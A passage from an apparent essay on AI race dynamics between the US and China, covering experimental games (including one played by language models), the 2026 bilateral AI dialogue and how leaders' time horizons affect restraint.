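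Falling behind made unsafe choices more likely, as the paper's title suggests, but the evidence for this is weaker. If both players had just chosen safely, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had themselves just made an unsafe choice, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The experimenters hadn't planned these comparisons, so a new experiment would have to confirm them.

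The pattern fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which the follower races until it catches up. It also suggests that if a country races because it is behind, and its rival races in response, both may take risks that neither intended.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game and also ran versions with three to five players. Before interpreting the models' choices, they tested whether the models understood the game. The models could often recall the rules but were weaker at keeping track of the race and calculating expected payoffs. Giving the models correct arithmetic, or relabeling the possible answers without changing the rules, sometimes changed their next move.

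The seven models that Pham and colleagues tested had no common strategy. Models with similar overall rates of unsafe choices reacted quite differently to risk, to their rival's moves and to being ahead or behind. Adding more players had no consistent effect. These results are a reason to be careful about using language models to simulate how governments would behave in an AI race.

Neither study tests patience directly. The chance of stopping was 20% after every round from the fifth on, for every group, so δ never varied. In ordinary repeated games, experienced players cooperate much more when the game is likely to continue. To test whether this is also true of AI races, experimenters would have to vary the stopping chance while keeping the prize and the risk of a setback the same. They could also replace the private setback with a disaster that hits both players. In the present game, players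 who cause a setback lose only their own winnings, so the players don't share the danger that leads them to hold back in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

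*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that some people compared the U.S.-China channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but that it wasn't clear what kind of incident would justify using it. Nearly two months later, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that there was still no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

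US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans for a US-China dialogue on AI in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The dialogue doesn't commit either country to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

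So neither government has yet promised any restraint in AI development. The talks could still affect the conditions for a later agreement. Better testing methods could speed up safety research, which favors pacing unless the players are very impatient. Warnings about incidents could convince both governments that the danger is greater than they thought. But a voluntary channel would do little to reveal a secret program, because a government hiding one would be unlikely to report it.

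It is unclear whether the next session took place in November as planned. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese government said "in November 2026". Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, a meeting that Bessent had said would advance the dialogue. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions no separate session on AI, but reports that Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control.

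The following day, Bessent said Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention military decisions. More than a week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

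A promise to keep humans in control of military decisions is easier to make than a promise to slow AI development, because both countries can keep building better models. It is also very hard to check, because a satellite can count missile launchers but can't show whether an officer studied a computer's recommendation or simply approved it. The promise therefore depends less on the threat of retaliation than on each government wanting human control for its own reasons. This is plausible, since few leaders would want a machine to start a war without them.

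Trump seems to value an American lead more than mutual restraint. When he and Xi agreed on the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve that lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing would require the leading side to let the other catch up. A president who ruled that out would keep racing however long he expected to stay in office. Trump's objection resembles those of the presidents who gave up their predecessors' arms agreements, mostly because they disliked the terms.

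*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that China and the United States remain divided over AI chips and American export controls. If the Chinese government thinks these controls are holding it back, it may see a joint slowdown as a way to make its disadvantage permanent.

### Two leaders with different horizons

Trump can't run again, and his term ends on 20 January 2029. In early December 2026 he had about 2.1 years left. Suppose he and Xi agreed to pace AI development, with the same yearly payoffs as in the running example, and China needed a year to respond to US cheating. A president who counted only his remaining time in office would keep the agreement only if he discounted the future at less than roughly 10% a year.

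Cheating gains the US president 2 points a year until the rival responds and then loses him 2 points a year, so he has reason to keep the agreement only if his remaining time in office is more than twice the detection lag. With a one-year lag, he would have reason to cheat from 20 January 2027, when he would have less than two years left, however low his discount rate. If the rival could respond within six months, he would have reason to keep the agreement until January 2028. With a one-month lag, he would have reason to keep it until November 2028.

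A president this selfish is an extreme case. Like the final-term leader in the earlier example, he would need only slight concern for his country's future to keep the agreement. He may also care about his reputation or his party's chances in 2028. But if he expected cheating to produce a decisive lead, slight concern for the future wouldn't stop him from cheating, because his country would benefit from that lead after he left office.

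The danger from AI might restrain a president sooner than the threat of retaliation would. In the rising-risk example with ten-year units, racing for 2.1 years creates a 7% chance of disaster. If the rival couldn't respond before the president left office, he would gain about 4.2 points by cheating. He would hold back if he expected to lose more than about 60 points in a disaster, equal to 20 years of the benefits of restraint. A selfish president might not think a disaster would be that bad for him, but one who believed it could kill millions of people almost certainly would.

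Xi has no fixed departure date. China's legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018, and his more powerful post as head of the Communist Party never had one. His current presidential term ends in March 2028, after a party congress due in autumn 2027, but he can stay on. He is 73 and has named no successor. If his prospects were like those of the average Soviet leader, whose effective discount factor was about 0.83 a year, he would keep the agreement as long as the United States could respond within about 3.7 years.

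On these assumptions, the American president has the shorter horizon, which limits how much restraint the two countries can sustain. That would change in January 2029, when a new president would have four years ahead and usually the hope of four more. She could be a more patient partner than Trump is now, even if she cared no more about the future than he does. But she might also dislike whatever Trump had agreed to, and since the dialogue isn't a treaty, she could drop it without asking the Senate.

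Xi therefore has to decide whether to make a deal with Trump or wait for his successor. A patient leader loses less by waiting, especially if he expects Chinese companies to be closer to American ones by 2029. Fearon describes the same problem, in which patient rivals hold out for better terms, but here both countries would be developing more dangerous AI systems while they waited.
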